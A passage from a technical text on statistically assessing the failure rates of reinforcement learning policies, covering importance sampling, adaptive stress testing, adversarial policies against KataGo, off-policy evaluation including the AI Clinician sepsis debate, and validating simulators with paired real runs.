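Errors in the predictor do not bias this estimate as long as every condition that can lead to failure has some chance of being selected. If the predictor rates a dangerous condition too low, the agent starts from it less often, but each failure there gets more weight. However, a poor predictor makes individual estimates vary more.

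Uesato and colleagues tested the method on a simulated racing car that must not hit the wall and a simulated human figure that must not fall over. The starting condition was the track's shape for the car and the initial pose for the figure. The search results are medians over five agents.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
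| Episodes to estimate the rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

"Estimate the rate" here means getting within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence. The predictor saves much less work on this task than on finding one failure, because estimating the rate requires sampling all the ways the agent can fail. It still made estimating the humanoid agent's failure rate practical. The developers had trained that agent for fewer than 300,000 episodes, so random testing would have taken longer than the training.

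A simpler search repeats the starting conditions that caused failures during training. On the humanoid, this took a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure, but for one agent it found none. An agent can learn to handle those conditions and still fail in others.

The predictor also helped choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. In random testing, 36 of the versions never failed, so the test could not rank those 36. The version chosen with the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

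All of this assumes that the weaker versions fail in ways related to the final agent's failures, which may not hold. *BlinkMimic* (2026) trains a humanoid robot to copy recorded movements. During training, the policy's actions are noisy and the conditions vary at random, so the failure statistics differ from those of the deployed policy. *BlinkMimic* therefore regularly runs the policy under deployment conditions to find where it still fails.

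### Searching for the likeliest path to a failure

Uesato and colleagues control only how an episode starts, but the danger may come later, such as when a forklift in the yard turns halfway through the crossing. Adaptive stress testing also controls events during the episode. A second reinforcement learning agent chooses the disturbances at each step, such as wind, sensor noise or the movements of other vehicles, and learns which sequences make the system fail.

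Almost any vehicle will crash if the disturbances are extreme enough, so the method looks for the likeliest sequence that ends in failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) rewards the second agent with the logarithm of each disturbance's probability. At the end, the agent receives a bonus if the system failed, or a penalty equal to the distance by which it avoided failure. Because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, likelier sequences of independent disturbances earn a higher total before the bonus or penalty. If a crash needs one forklift swerve with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the sequence scores −9.2 before the bonus. A crash that needs three independent disturbances, each with a probability of 1 in 10, scores −6.9, so the search favours it.

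Lee and colleagues first used the method to test prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They defined failure as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found a failure in 18 of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters among three. In a comparison on two-aircraft encounters with equal computing time, random sampling found no failures.

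Some of the failures were useful to the developers. In one, all three aircraft received the same instruction to climb, so they came closer together horizontally without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X team already knew of this problem and was working on it. Other failures required a pilot to accelerate suddenly towards another aircraft. The researchers considered this even less likely than their model implied, because the simulator left out the early warnings that pilots receive.

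A variant of the method searches for cases in which one system fails and another does not. Across 2,700 encounters, Lee and colleagues found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only its predecessor did. An assessor could use the same comparison after a policy update to look for failures the update introduced.

Later work extended adaptive stress testing to other systems. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found likelier failures with deep reinforcement learning than with the tree search used for ACAS X. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) found more failures, and likelier ones, with adaptive stress testing than with baseline methods.

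Most of these tests used research prototypes or simple driving models. The strongest recent test is *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026), which applies two search methods, adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based failure sampling, to a commercial self-driving truck system in simulation. Another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the search adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Diffusion-based failure sampling trains a generative model on the most dangerous 30% of error sequences, generates new ones from it and repeats the process.

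| Method | Episodes | Share ending in a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | About 3% | $0.52 |

Adaptive stress testing found far more collisions than diffusion-based sampling, but it tended to repeat one pattern. The collisions that diffusion-based sampling found were more varied and came from sensor errors that were much more likely under the assumed noise. Four of its nine collisions were unavoidable because the truck could not have braked hard enough, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

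The random trials give better evidence of the truck's failure rate than the two search percentages, which are not failure rates. With no collisions in 2,000 episodes, the rate in this scenario is below 0.15% at 95% confidence. That bound depends on the noise model, which describes the largest sensor errors the specification allows, not errors measured on a truck. The truck's planner uses rules and mathematical optimisation instead of a learned policy. The search methods need only the planner's inputs and outputs, so an assessor could apply them to a learned policy in the same way, but this test does not show how well they would work.

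### Recombining episodes to find faults

Search-based testing borrows methods from software testing. In *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (2024), Zolfagharian presents STARLA, a genetic algorithm that starts with recorded episodes and combines them into new ones. It favours episodes with a low reward, a high predicted chance of a fault, or many steps at which the agent barely preferred its chosen action to the next best.

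To combine two episodes, the algorithm finds a state in each that the agent values almost identically, then joins the beginning of one episode to the end of the other at those states. It also makes small changes to individual states, such as shifting a cart's position, and runs the agent from there. A combined episode may be impossible in practice, so STARLA runs the final candidates in the simulator and discards those the agent does not reproduce.

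Zolfagharian compared STARLA with random testing on two simple control tasks, giving both methods the same number of episodes. On Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, STARLA found an average of 2,367 faulty episodes out of 5,441, and random testing found 1,789. On Mountain Car, where the agent drives an underpowered car up a hill, STARLA found an average of 466 out of 2,948, and random testing found 390. Random testing found faults in about 33% of Cart-Pole episodes and 13% of Mountain Car episodes, so the results show an advantage on agents that fail often but provide little evidence about rare failures.

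The final check is also lenient. If the agent chooses an action that differs from the stored episode, STARLA replaces what the agent observes with the stored state and tries again. Zolfagharian justifies this by noting that real sensors are imperfect, and most replaced states were similar to the originals. An assessor should still record which faults depended on a replacement.

### Opponents trained to exploit a policy

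A policy can perform very well on average and still have a weakness that an opponent can exploit almost every time. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent against KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. The opponent did not play Go well, but it won more than 97% of its games by drawing KataGo into serious blunders. Human experts learned to use the same strategy without a computer's help.

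KataGo's main weakness is that it often fails to recognise when a group of stones that forms a ring is about to be captured, which amateurs easily learn to see. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. In one, KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its training, and the resulting program never lost to the original opponent. But when the researchers trained that opponent further, using 8% as much computing power as the defence, it won 92% of games.

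The researchers then alternated between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds. A new attacker beat the final defender in 81% of games with less than 5% of the defender's computing power. Switching KataGo to a different type of neural network did not remove the weakness either. The defences did make attacks harder, especially when the program examined more positions before each move. At 65,536 positions per move, the last attacker from the nine rounds won 42% of games.

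These win rates are not failure probabilities under an operational profile, because ordinary players do not search for the weakness. They matter when somebody could gain from making the agent fail, or when people who work near it learn how it behaves. They also show why repeating old attacks is a weak test of a repair. Tseng and colleagues found that most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring, so an assessor should run a new search against the repaired policy.

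### How a search can mislead

A search that finds no failures is only weak evidence that none exist. Lee and colleagues found no failure in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, and could not tell whether failures were impossible in those encounters or the search had missed them. Showing that there are no failures requires formal proof. An assessor can at least check the search by running it on an older version of the policy with known faults and counting how many of them it finds.

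A poor sampler can also make a dangerous policy look safe. Suppose the robot's 10 failures per million crossings consist of two at a blind corner and eight on a wet ramp, and the sampler makes the corner failures 10,000 times likelier but the ramp failures ten times rarer. In 1,000 crossings, the assessor will see about 20 corner failures and almost certainly none on the ramp, so the estimate will be about two per million, a fifth of the true rate. Roughly once in 1,250 such trials, a ramp failure will appear with a weight of 10 and push the estimate up to 1 in 100. The estimator is unbiased only because these rare overestimates offset the low estimates that nearly all trials give.

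*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which studies rare outputs of language models, calls this problem under-coverage. One precaution is to take some of the episodes from ordinary use. If these make up a tenth of the total, no weight can exceed 10. Every failure then has some chance of appearing, but this would not help with the ramp, where the failures already have a weight of 10. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar mixture to choose training scenarios for robots. The paper warns that weights can still become large and that its predictor only ranks scenarios by risk, so the score is not a failure probability.

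Weights grow fastest when the sampler controls every step, because the ratios multiply. If each of a trajectory's 50 disturbances is four-fifths as likely under the sampler as in real use, the trajectory's weight is 1.25⁵⁰, or about 70,000. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) reduce this problem with a network that uses the current state to choose how to sample the next disturbance. They trained it to imitate the whole range of failures instead of only the most likely one. On four test systems, the method's estimates were more accurate than those from random sampling and earlier importance sampling methods.

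The exact binomial interval does not apply when failures have different weights. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with guarantees that hold for a limited number of samples. A separate random trial is a simpler safeguard, because its upper bound on the failure rate holds even if the directed search missed some failures.

Every weight also depends on the probabilities assumed for real use, and *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) notes that realistic test programmes rarely have an explicit model of them. If the assumed probabilities are wrong, the weights will be wrong too, and running more episodes will not correct them. A failure found in a simulator may be impossible in the real yard, so the assessor needs separate evidence that the simulator is valid.

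### What to record

A list of failures is hard to interpret without a description of the search that produced it. The table shows what an assessor might record for the yard robot.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Search budget | Policy version 14; 1,000 directed crossings and 30,000 random ones, plus 200,000 training episodes for the predictor |
| Coverage | Surface, light, load and forklift movements varied; number of crossings for each combination; snow not tested |
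| Each failure | Collision at the blind corner at dusk; avoidable; repeated in 9 of 10 reruns |
| Likelihood in use | Probability of the conditions under the operational profile, with the source of each figure |
| Estimated rate | Weighted estimate and interval; largest share contributed by a single failure; upper bound from the random crossings |
| Check of the search | Found 7 of 8 known faults in version 11; missed one on the wet ramp |

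The last entry would be a reason to distrust a low estimate for version 14, because the search has already missed one failure on the ramp.

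## Using logged data and simulators as evidence

A site that already runs one policy has months of records, and most developers have a simulator. An assessor who would otherwise need 30,000 real crossings may want to use both. The records come from the real yard but were made under a different policy, while the simulator can run the new policy only in an artificial yard. The assessor has to correct for the difference in policy or yard before using either source as evidence.

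### Reweighting old logs

Off-policy evaluation uses data from one policy to estimate how another would perform. Let $\pi_b$ be the policy that produced the log and $\pi_e$ the new one. Importance sampling works here too, with the old policy as the sampler, so the weight of a trajectory is

$$w(\tau)=\frac{p_0(s_0)\prod_t \pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{p_0(s_0)\prod_t \pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

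The starting conditions and the environment's responses cancel, so the assessor needs no model of the yard, only the probability that each policy gives to each logged action. The estimate is again the weighted share of failures, and its average over possible logs is the true value:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[w\,\mathbf{1}_F]=\sum_\tau p_{\pi_b}(\tau)\,\frac{p_{\pi_e}(\tau)}{p_{\pi_b}(\tau)}\,\mathbf{1}_F(\tau)=p_F(\pi_e)$$

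Suppose the yard robot has made 10,000 crossings under a policy that, when the forklift lane is busy, goes half the time and waits half the time. The assessor wants to estimate how often "always go" would crash. In 8,000 crossings the lane is clear and both policies go, so the weight is 1. In 1,000 the lane is busy and the robot goes at once, so the weight is 1/0.5 = 2, and 50 of these crossings end in a crash. In the last 1,000 the robot waits, which "always go" never does, so the weight is 0. The estimated crash rate is 2 × 50 / 10,000 = 1%, which is correct.

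### Why long episodes defeat the method

That example has one decision that matters. With more decisions, the ratios multiply. Suppose the logging policy picks each of two actions half the time at every step, and the new policy picks one of them with probability 0.9. The ratio is then 1.8 for the favoured action and 0.2 for the other. Its average is 1, as it should be, but the average of its square is

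$$0.5\times1.8^2+0.5\times0.2^2=1.64$$

Over $T$ steps, the mean squared weight is $1.64^T$. As a rule of thumb, $n$ logged trajectories give an estimate about as precise as $n/1.64^T$ runs of the new policy would.

| Steps | Mean squared weight | What 20,000 logged trajectories are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | About 12,200 |
| 5 | 11.9 | About 1,700 |
| 10 | 141 | About 140 |
| 20 | 19,800 | About 1 |

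The log contains too little of what the new policy would do. The new policy takes the favoured action at all 20 steps in 12% of its episodes, while the old policy does so in about one episode in a million. A log of 20,000 trajectories therefore has only a 2% chance of including such an episode. If it does include one, and that episode ends in failure, its weight of about 127,000 pushes the estimated failure probability above 6, even though a probability cannot exceed 1.

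Logs are far more useful when the policy changes only slightly. If the new policy picks the favoured action with probability 0.55 instead of 0.9, the mean squared weight over 20 steps is 1.22, and the same log is worth about 16,400 trajectories. Steps at which the two policies have the same action probabilities don't increase the mean squared weight, because the ratio there is 1. If an update changes the robot's behaviour at only three of the 600 actions in a crossing, the assessor should count three steps.

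### Accepting some bias to reduce the variance

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of trajectories:

$$\hat p_F=\frac{\sum_i w(\tau_i)\,\mathbf{1}_F(\tau_i)}{\sum_i w(\tau_i)}$$

The result always lies between 0 and 1 and usually varies much less, but it is biased when the log is small. With a single logged trajectory, the weight cancels, so the estimate is just the old policy's result. The bias disappears as the log grows, though in a long task that may require an enormous log.

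Fitted-Q evaluation avoids trajectory weights. It trains a model $\hat Q(s,a)$ to predict the chance of a later failure if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the new policy from then on. The training repeats one step many times, fitting $\hat Q$ to

$$r+\sum_{a'}\pi_e(a'\mid s')\,\hat Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is 1 if this step ends in failure and 0 otherwise, $s'$ is the next state, and the sum is 0 once the episode has ended. In the lane example, the method can learn from all 1,500 occasions on which the robot drove into a busy lane, including the 500 when it had waited first. Importance sampling discards those 500. The variance is therefore lower, but the estimate is biased if the model fits badly, if the recorded state leaves out something that matters, or if the log contains few examples of the action. In that last case, the model's prediction is an extrapolation.

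Doubly robust estimators start from such a model and use the weights only to correct its errors. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) introduced the version for sequences of decisions. Let $\hat V(s)$ be the model's average prediction over the new policy's actions, and $\rho_t$ the ratio of action probabilities at step $t$. Working backwards from the end of a logged trajectory, the estimator computes

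$$D_t=\hat V(s_t)+\rho_t\big(r_t+D_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

and then averages $D_0$ over the log. Suppose the model puts the chance of a crash from driving into a busy lane at 4%, when it is really 5%. The model alone predicts crashes in 0.2 × 4% = 0.8% of crossings for "always go". In the 1,000 logged crossings where the robot went at once, it predicts 40 crashes, 10 too few. Each counts double, which adds 20 in 10,000 and gives the correct 1%.

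The estimate is unbiased if the logging probabilities are right, even when the model is wrong. But the corrections still contain products of ratios, so a poor model in a long task makes the variance high again. A weighted version reduces the variance but adds some bias.

### What has to be true of the log

Every off-policy method needs overlap, which means the old policy must have had some chance of taking any action the new policy might take in the same state. Many deployed policies always pick the same action in the same state, so their logs contain no direct evidence about any other action. A developer who expects to need such evidence can have the policy choose at random among options already known to be safe, and record the probability of each choice.

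Poor overlap usually shows in the weights. The standard check is the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, which equals $n$ when all weights are equal and falls towards 1 when one trajectory dominates. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated learned treatment policies on a registry of stroke patients, and its evaluation failed this check. The effective sample size was 93.6 out of 44,894 patients, or 0.21%, while a common rule of thumb is at least 10%. The largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. Doubly robust and fitted-Q estimates also differed by 0.055, above the tolerance of 0.02. Adjusting the reward for confounding reduced the difference to 0.007.

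The other condition is that the log has no hidden confounders, which are unrecorded factors that influence both the choice of action and the outcome. Suppose an operator drives the yard robot past a blind corner by remote control and can see the whole yard from a window. On one pass in ten, a forklift is coming and the operator stops. The log contains only the robot's sensor readings, which look the same whether or not a forklift is coming. In 10,000 passes, the operator drives on 9,000 times and never crashes.

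For a policy that always drives on, each of those 9,000 passes has a weight of 1/0.9 = 1.11. The weights are equal, so the effective sample size is 9,000. The estimated crash rate is zero, but the policy would actually drive into the path of a forklift on one pass in ten. No calculation on this log can reveal the problem, so someone has to ask what the operator could see. The same kind of problem arises in medicine, where doctors notice far more than they write down. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, calls the assumption of no unmeasured confounding "rarely true".

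Human decisions add another difficulty because nobody knows the probabilities with which a doctor or an operator picks each action, and the assessor has to estimate them from the log. However, *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes work by Hanna and colleagues in which estimated probabilities gave a lower error than the true ones. If the robot happened to go in 1,040 of the 2,000 crossings with a busy lane, a weight of 2,000/1,040 corrects for the chance excess, while the weight of 2 based on the true probability does not. But the estimate can only use what the log recorded, so it does not help with the blind corner.

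### The AI Clinician

The best-known test of these methods concerns sepsis, in which an infection leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels to raise blood pressure. They don't know exactly how much of each a patient needs, and trying an untested policy on patients would be unethical, so old patient records are an obvious source of evidence.

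In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained a policy on 80% of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one teaching hospital. Every four hours, the policy chose one of 25 combinations of doses. Survival earned a reward and death a penalty, so a policy's value lay between −100 and +100. They built 500 models, used the remaining patients to select the one with the highest lower confidence bound, and tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. Weighted importance sampling gave the AI policy a median value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. Wighton's news story for the university, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, reported that the system's decisions matched or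 beat the doctors' 98% of the time.

The size of the claimed effect was itself a reason for caution. Without discounting, a value of 84.5 corresponds to a death rate of about 8%, while 16.4% of the patients in the test data died in hospital. According to the paper, 10 to 15 years of attempts to find new treatments that lower sepsis mortality had all failed.

A few months before the AI Clinician appeared, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) examined a very similar policy. Three of the AI Clinician's developers worked on the study, which used the same hospital database and also divided patients' conditions into 750 states. Its results therefore show how the method behaves on such data, though the study did not test the final AI Clinician.

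The test set had 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 had received exactly the treatment that the learned policy recommended at every step, so the rest had a weight of zero. If five of those 25 had died, the exact 95% interval for the death rate would run from 7% to 41%. The 25 also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

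The estimators gave very different results. Those without weighting gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. A model-based estimate put the learned policy at about 70, although a value of 50 already implied that nobody died. One weighted method ranked "never treat anyone" above every other policy, including the doctors', because it evaluated that policy using only patients who received neither drug, and they were less ill to begin with.

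Gottesman and colleagues also examined the low mortality among patients whose doses matched the recommendation. They plotted mortality against the difference between actual and recommended doses for a policy that picked doses at random and for one that never treated. Both curves had the same U shape as the learned policy's, with the fewest deaths where actual and recommended doses agreed, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable. Very ill patients receive large doses and often die, so mortality is high where doses differ greatly from almost any recommendation.

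Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician in 2019, reporting that a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of their runs. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that Jeter's group had built its own model from only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs, so its results were weak evidence on whether the original work is reproducible. They agree that the estimate for giving no drugs covers only the healthiest patients, but deny that the AI policy benefits in the same way. If it did, they argue, it would mostly recommend no treatment, whereas it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give.

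That argument concerns what the system learned. The selection effect arises later, in the evaluation, and depends on which patients happened to receive the recommended doses throughout. According to the reply, doctors also chose the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. This gives some overlap between their choices and the recommendations at each step, but very little over a whole stay. In the original test data, patients received roughly the recommended amount of fluid 36% of the time. If matches at different steps were independent, 13 in a row would occur in about one in 600,000 patients. They are not independent, because a patient who needs no drugs can match repeatedly. This is why the patients who do match are likely to be healthier.

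As a further check in the reply, the researchers used their model of how patients' conditions change to predict mortality under the doctors' own treatment. The model predicted 22.47%, and the actual figure was 22.5%. This is convincing evidence for the model on treatments that doctors often gave, but not on the new combinations. Komorowski and colleagues themselves described the system as "nowhere near ready" to be a medical device that recommends doses directly, and wanted tests on new patients first.

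Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four clinical hazards for the AI Clinician and used unsafe scenarios to limit its actions. According to the registry entry for Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, an earlier study ran the system in shadow mode, where off-duty doctors saw batches of patient data and its advice could not affect care. XP2 would test whether using the system at the bedside is feasible in four intensive-care units, ahead of a randomised trial. The entry lists XP2 as not yet enrolling.

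*Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care* (Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the AI Clinician could be useful earlier, in the emergency department. According to *Beyond Prediction* (2025), fewer than 1% of patients there had complete data by the sixth hour, and 49% received no treatment.

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals to study a narrower question, when to start vasopressin in patients already receiving another drug. Studying a single decision shortens the horizon considerably. Lesnick, summarising the study for JournalFeed, reports that patients treated as the model recommended had lower odds of dying in hospital (an adjusted odds ratio of 0.81). But the model recommended vasopressin for 87% of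 patients and only 31% received it, so at least 56% were not treated as it recommended. The result justifies a trial. The critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah points out in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that it does not show that the model decides better than doctors.

### Validating a simulator for one claim

A simulator removes the problem of overlap, because the assessor can run the new policy in it as often as they like. The remaining problem is the simulation-to-reality gap, the difference between the agent's behaviour in the simulator and in the real system. The size of this gap depends on the claim being assessed. For example, a simulator that models brakes accurately but lighting crudely may provide good evidence about stopping distances but be useless for assessing how often the camera misses forklifts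 at dusk.

A direct way to check the simulator is to pair its runs with real ones. For each real crossing, the assessor records the surface, light, load and forklift movements, recreates them in the simulator and runs the same policy version. Comparing only the total failures can mislead. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, the real and simulated robots each fail ten times, but all the real failures are among the 100 crossings at dusk and all the simulated ones are among the 200 in rain. If winter raises the shares of crossings at dusk and in rain to 30% each, the simulator will predict a failure rate of 1.5%, while the real rate will be 3%.

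Small samples can also hide a large gap between simulated and real failure rates. If the robot fails in 4 of 100 real crossings and in 4% of simulated ones, the true real-world rate could still be anywhere from 1.1% to 9.9% (at 95% confidence). Including old versions of the policy that fail often helps, since they produce more failures to compare. The assessor also needs pairs that nobody used to tune the simulator.

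Pairing simulated and real runs is difficult because two real runs from the same start can end differently. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) used the same random seed in the simulator and on the robot. They also replaced each single simulated run with the average of 20, whose starting positions varied within a two-centimetre square. They had adjusted the simulator's lighting until the policy performed as well as possible. This is reasonable if real trials later correct the result, but it would bias an uncorrected estimate towards success, so an assessor should check for such adjustments.

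### Ranking policies and predicting failure rates

Like the offline scores discussed earlier, a simulator can rank policies correctly but get their failure rates wrong. The table compares two invented simulators on three policies.

| | Real failure rate | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Policy 2 | 2% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Policy 3 | 4% | 0.4% | 4.2% |

Simulator A ranks the policies correctly, and its rates have a correlation of 1 with the real rates, but each is a tenth of the real value. Simulator B puts the first two policies in the wrong order, but its rates are never off by more than 0.6 percentage points. A developer should prefer A, but an assessor with a limit of 1% should prefer B, because all three policies would pass on A's rates.

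Robotics researchers usually report two measures of relative performance. One is the Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates. *WorldEval* (2025) treats a correlation close to 1 as the mark of a good substitute. The other is the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which is the largest real performance gap between each policy and any policy the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, averaged over all policies. Simulator A has an MMRV of zero, the best possible score. Simulator B swaps two of the three policies, whose real performance differs by one percentage point, so its MMRV is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.7 percentage points.

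The distinction matters particularly for learned world models, which many groups now propose as test environments. These are neural networks that predict what a robot's cameras will show after each action. Nobody has to build the scene by hand, but the network can predict events that would not happen in reality.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tested a world model against 540 real robot sessions, the same 90 for each of six policies. The model generated a video of each session from its first image and the policy's actions, and GPT-5 judged whether the task had succeeded. The predicted and real success rates correlated at 0.983, which shows that the model can predict the results of known actions. But the policies never reacted to the generated images, so the test doesn't establish whether the model can replace the robot when a new policy has to respond to what it sees.

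*Physical Canvas* (2026) ran the policies inside the world model and obtained weaker agreement. It compared three kinds of policy on four tasks, using three batches of 20 scenes for each combination. Adding what the paper calls state supervision to the world model's training raised the average correlation with real success rates from 0.602 to 0.885.

Success rates predicted by world models tend to be too high. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared predicted outcomes with those from a conventional simulator, not real robots, for 240 action sequences in 24 combinations of task, difficulty and policy. An existing world model often showed the task completed after the robot had failed to grasp the object. Further training reduced the average error in the success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, with a rank correlation of 0.937. That is accurate enough to tell a weak policy from a strong one, but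 far too inaccurate to verify a limit of one failure in 100. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both world models it tested made real tasks look easier than they were, though it had only five real runs for each task and policy. One model still ranked the policies more accurately than the other.

*GigaWorld-1* (2026) lists the risk profile among the properties an evaluator should preserve, but its main measure is again a correlation between success rates. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) warns of a further problem, which is that a policy trained inside a world model may learn to exploit the model's mistakes. Testing the policy in the same model would then reward those exploits again.

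### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

Even a biased simulator can contribute to a valid estimate if real runs measure the bias. Badithela and colleagues do this with prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that corrects a large number of cheap predictions with a small number of true results. Let $Y_i$ be the outcome of a real run, $f_i$ the outcome of its simulated partner, and $f_j$ the outcomes of $N$ further simulated runs. The simplest version of the estimate is

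$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

Suppose the yard robot fails in 1.2% of 10,000 simulated crossings. In 300 paired crossings, it fails six times (2%) in reality and three times (1%) in the simulator. The simulator therefore underestimates the failure rate by one percentage point, so the corrected estimate is 1.2% + 1% = 2.2%.

More simulation can make the first term as precise as needed. The second term still depends on the real runs, and it is precise only if the simulated robot tends to fail in the same crossings as the real one. If real and simulated outcomes have equal variance, their difference varies less than the real outcome alone only when their correlation is above 0.5. Below 0.5, this version of the formula gives a less precise estimate than the real runs alone.

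Badithela and colleagues tested their method, SureSim, on a robot arm that had learned to put a toy tomato on a plate. They wanted to estimate its average score on about 120 other objects, where a complete success scored 1 and a partial one scored less. With 60 objects tested both on the real robot and in simulation, plus 700 additional simulations, the width of the 90% interval averaged 0.16, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. SureSim needed over 25% fewer real trials than would have been needed to reach the same precision without simulation. The correlation between the paired real and simulated results was 0.72.

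For another policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%. When the researchers left out that policy's hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations no longer helped. The interval did not become falsely narrow, which is the method's main attraction. In a separate check, the intervals from an older technique, control variates, missed the true value more often as the researchers added simulations.

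The guarantee assumes that the paired and the additional runs come from the same distribution. In this experiment, the extra simulated objects came from a public collection, filtered to resemble the real ones, so the assumption held only approximately. The method also requires the tester to fix the number of trials in advance. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines simulation with a running score like the one in N-SCORE, so the tester can stop at any time and still have a valid interval. So far the approach has been shown only on synthetic examples.

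Savings of this size concern average performance. For rare failures, simulation reduces the number of real trials hardly at all unless the assessor makes further assumptions. A real failure either has a simulated counterpart or it does not, so

$$p_{\text{real}}\le p_{\text{sim}}+\Pr(\text{the real run fails and its simulated partner does not})$$

A million simulated crossings without a failure can make the first term tiny, but only pairs can bound the second term. Observing $n$ pairs without such a mismatch gives the same upper bound as observing $n$ real crossings without a failure. Establishing an upper bound of one failure in 10,000 crossings therefore still takes about 30,000 real crossings.

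An assessor can reduce that number by arguing that the simulator is accurate for the failure in question, using evidence such as separate measurements of braking distances and sensor range. The claim then depends on that argument as well as on the runs, much as the conservative Bayesian calculation depended on its prior.

### Which evidence suits which claim

The table applies when the log records action probabilities and paired runs have validated the simulator for the claim. Where the table lists the real system, the developer can begin with restricted, supervised use.

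| Claim | Logs from another policy | Simulator | Real system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small update has not changed a common failure rate much | Can support it, if the effective sample is large and no confounder is hidden | Useful as a second check | A short confirming trial |
| A policy that acts very differently is safe over long episodes | Cannot support it | Can reject bad policies and reveal hazards | Needed |
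| Policy A is better than policy B | Only if both are close to the logged policy | Can support it for policies like those in the paired runs | Needed when the two are close |
| The average success rate is within a stated interval | Only with good overlap at every step that matters | Can support it together with paired real runs | Needed, but perhaps a fifth to a quarter fewer trials |
| The policy fails at most once in 10,000 episodes | Only for a nearly identical policy with tens of thousands of effective episodes | Not by itself | Needed, unless other evidence limits the gap |
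| A particular failure can happen | Yes, if the log contains it and the new policy could act the same way | Suggests candidates | Evidence that the conditions can occur |
| The failure rate stays the same as people adapt to the agent | Only for the policy that was in use | Only if the model of people's reactions is itself validated | Needed, over months |

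## Proving properties of a policy with formal methods

A formal proof can cover every run from a set of starting states, whereas trials and simulations only give evidence about the runs that somebody carried out. However, the proof applies to a mathematical model, which consists of the trained network, equations for how the surroundings respond, the set of starting states, limits on disturbances and usually a time limit. If the real system departs from any of these, the proof may not hold for it.

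### Checking a single decision

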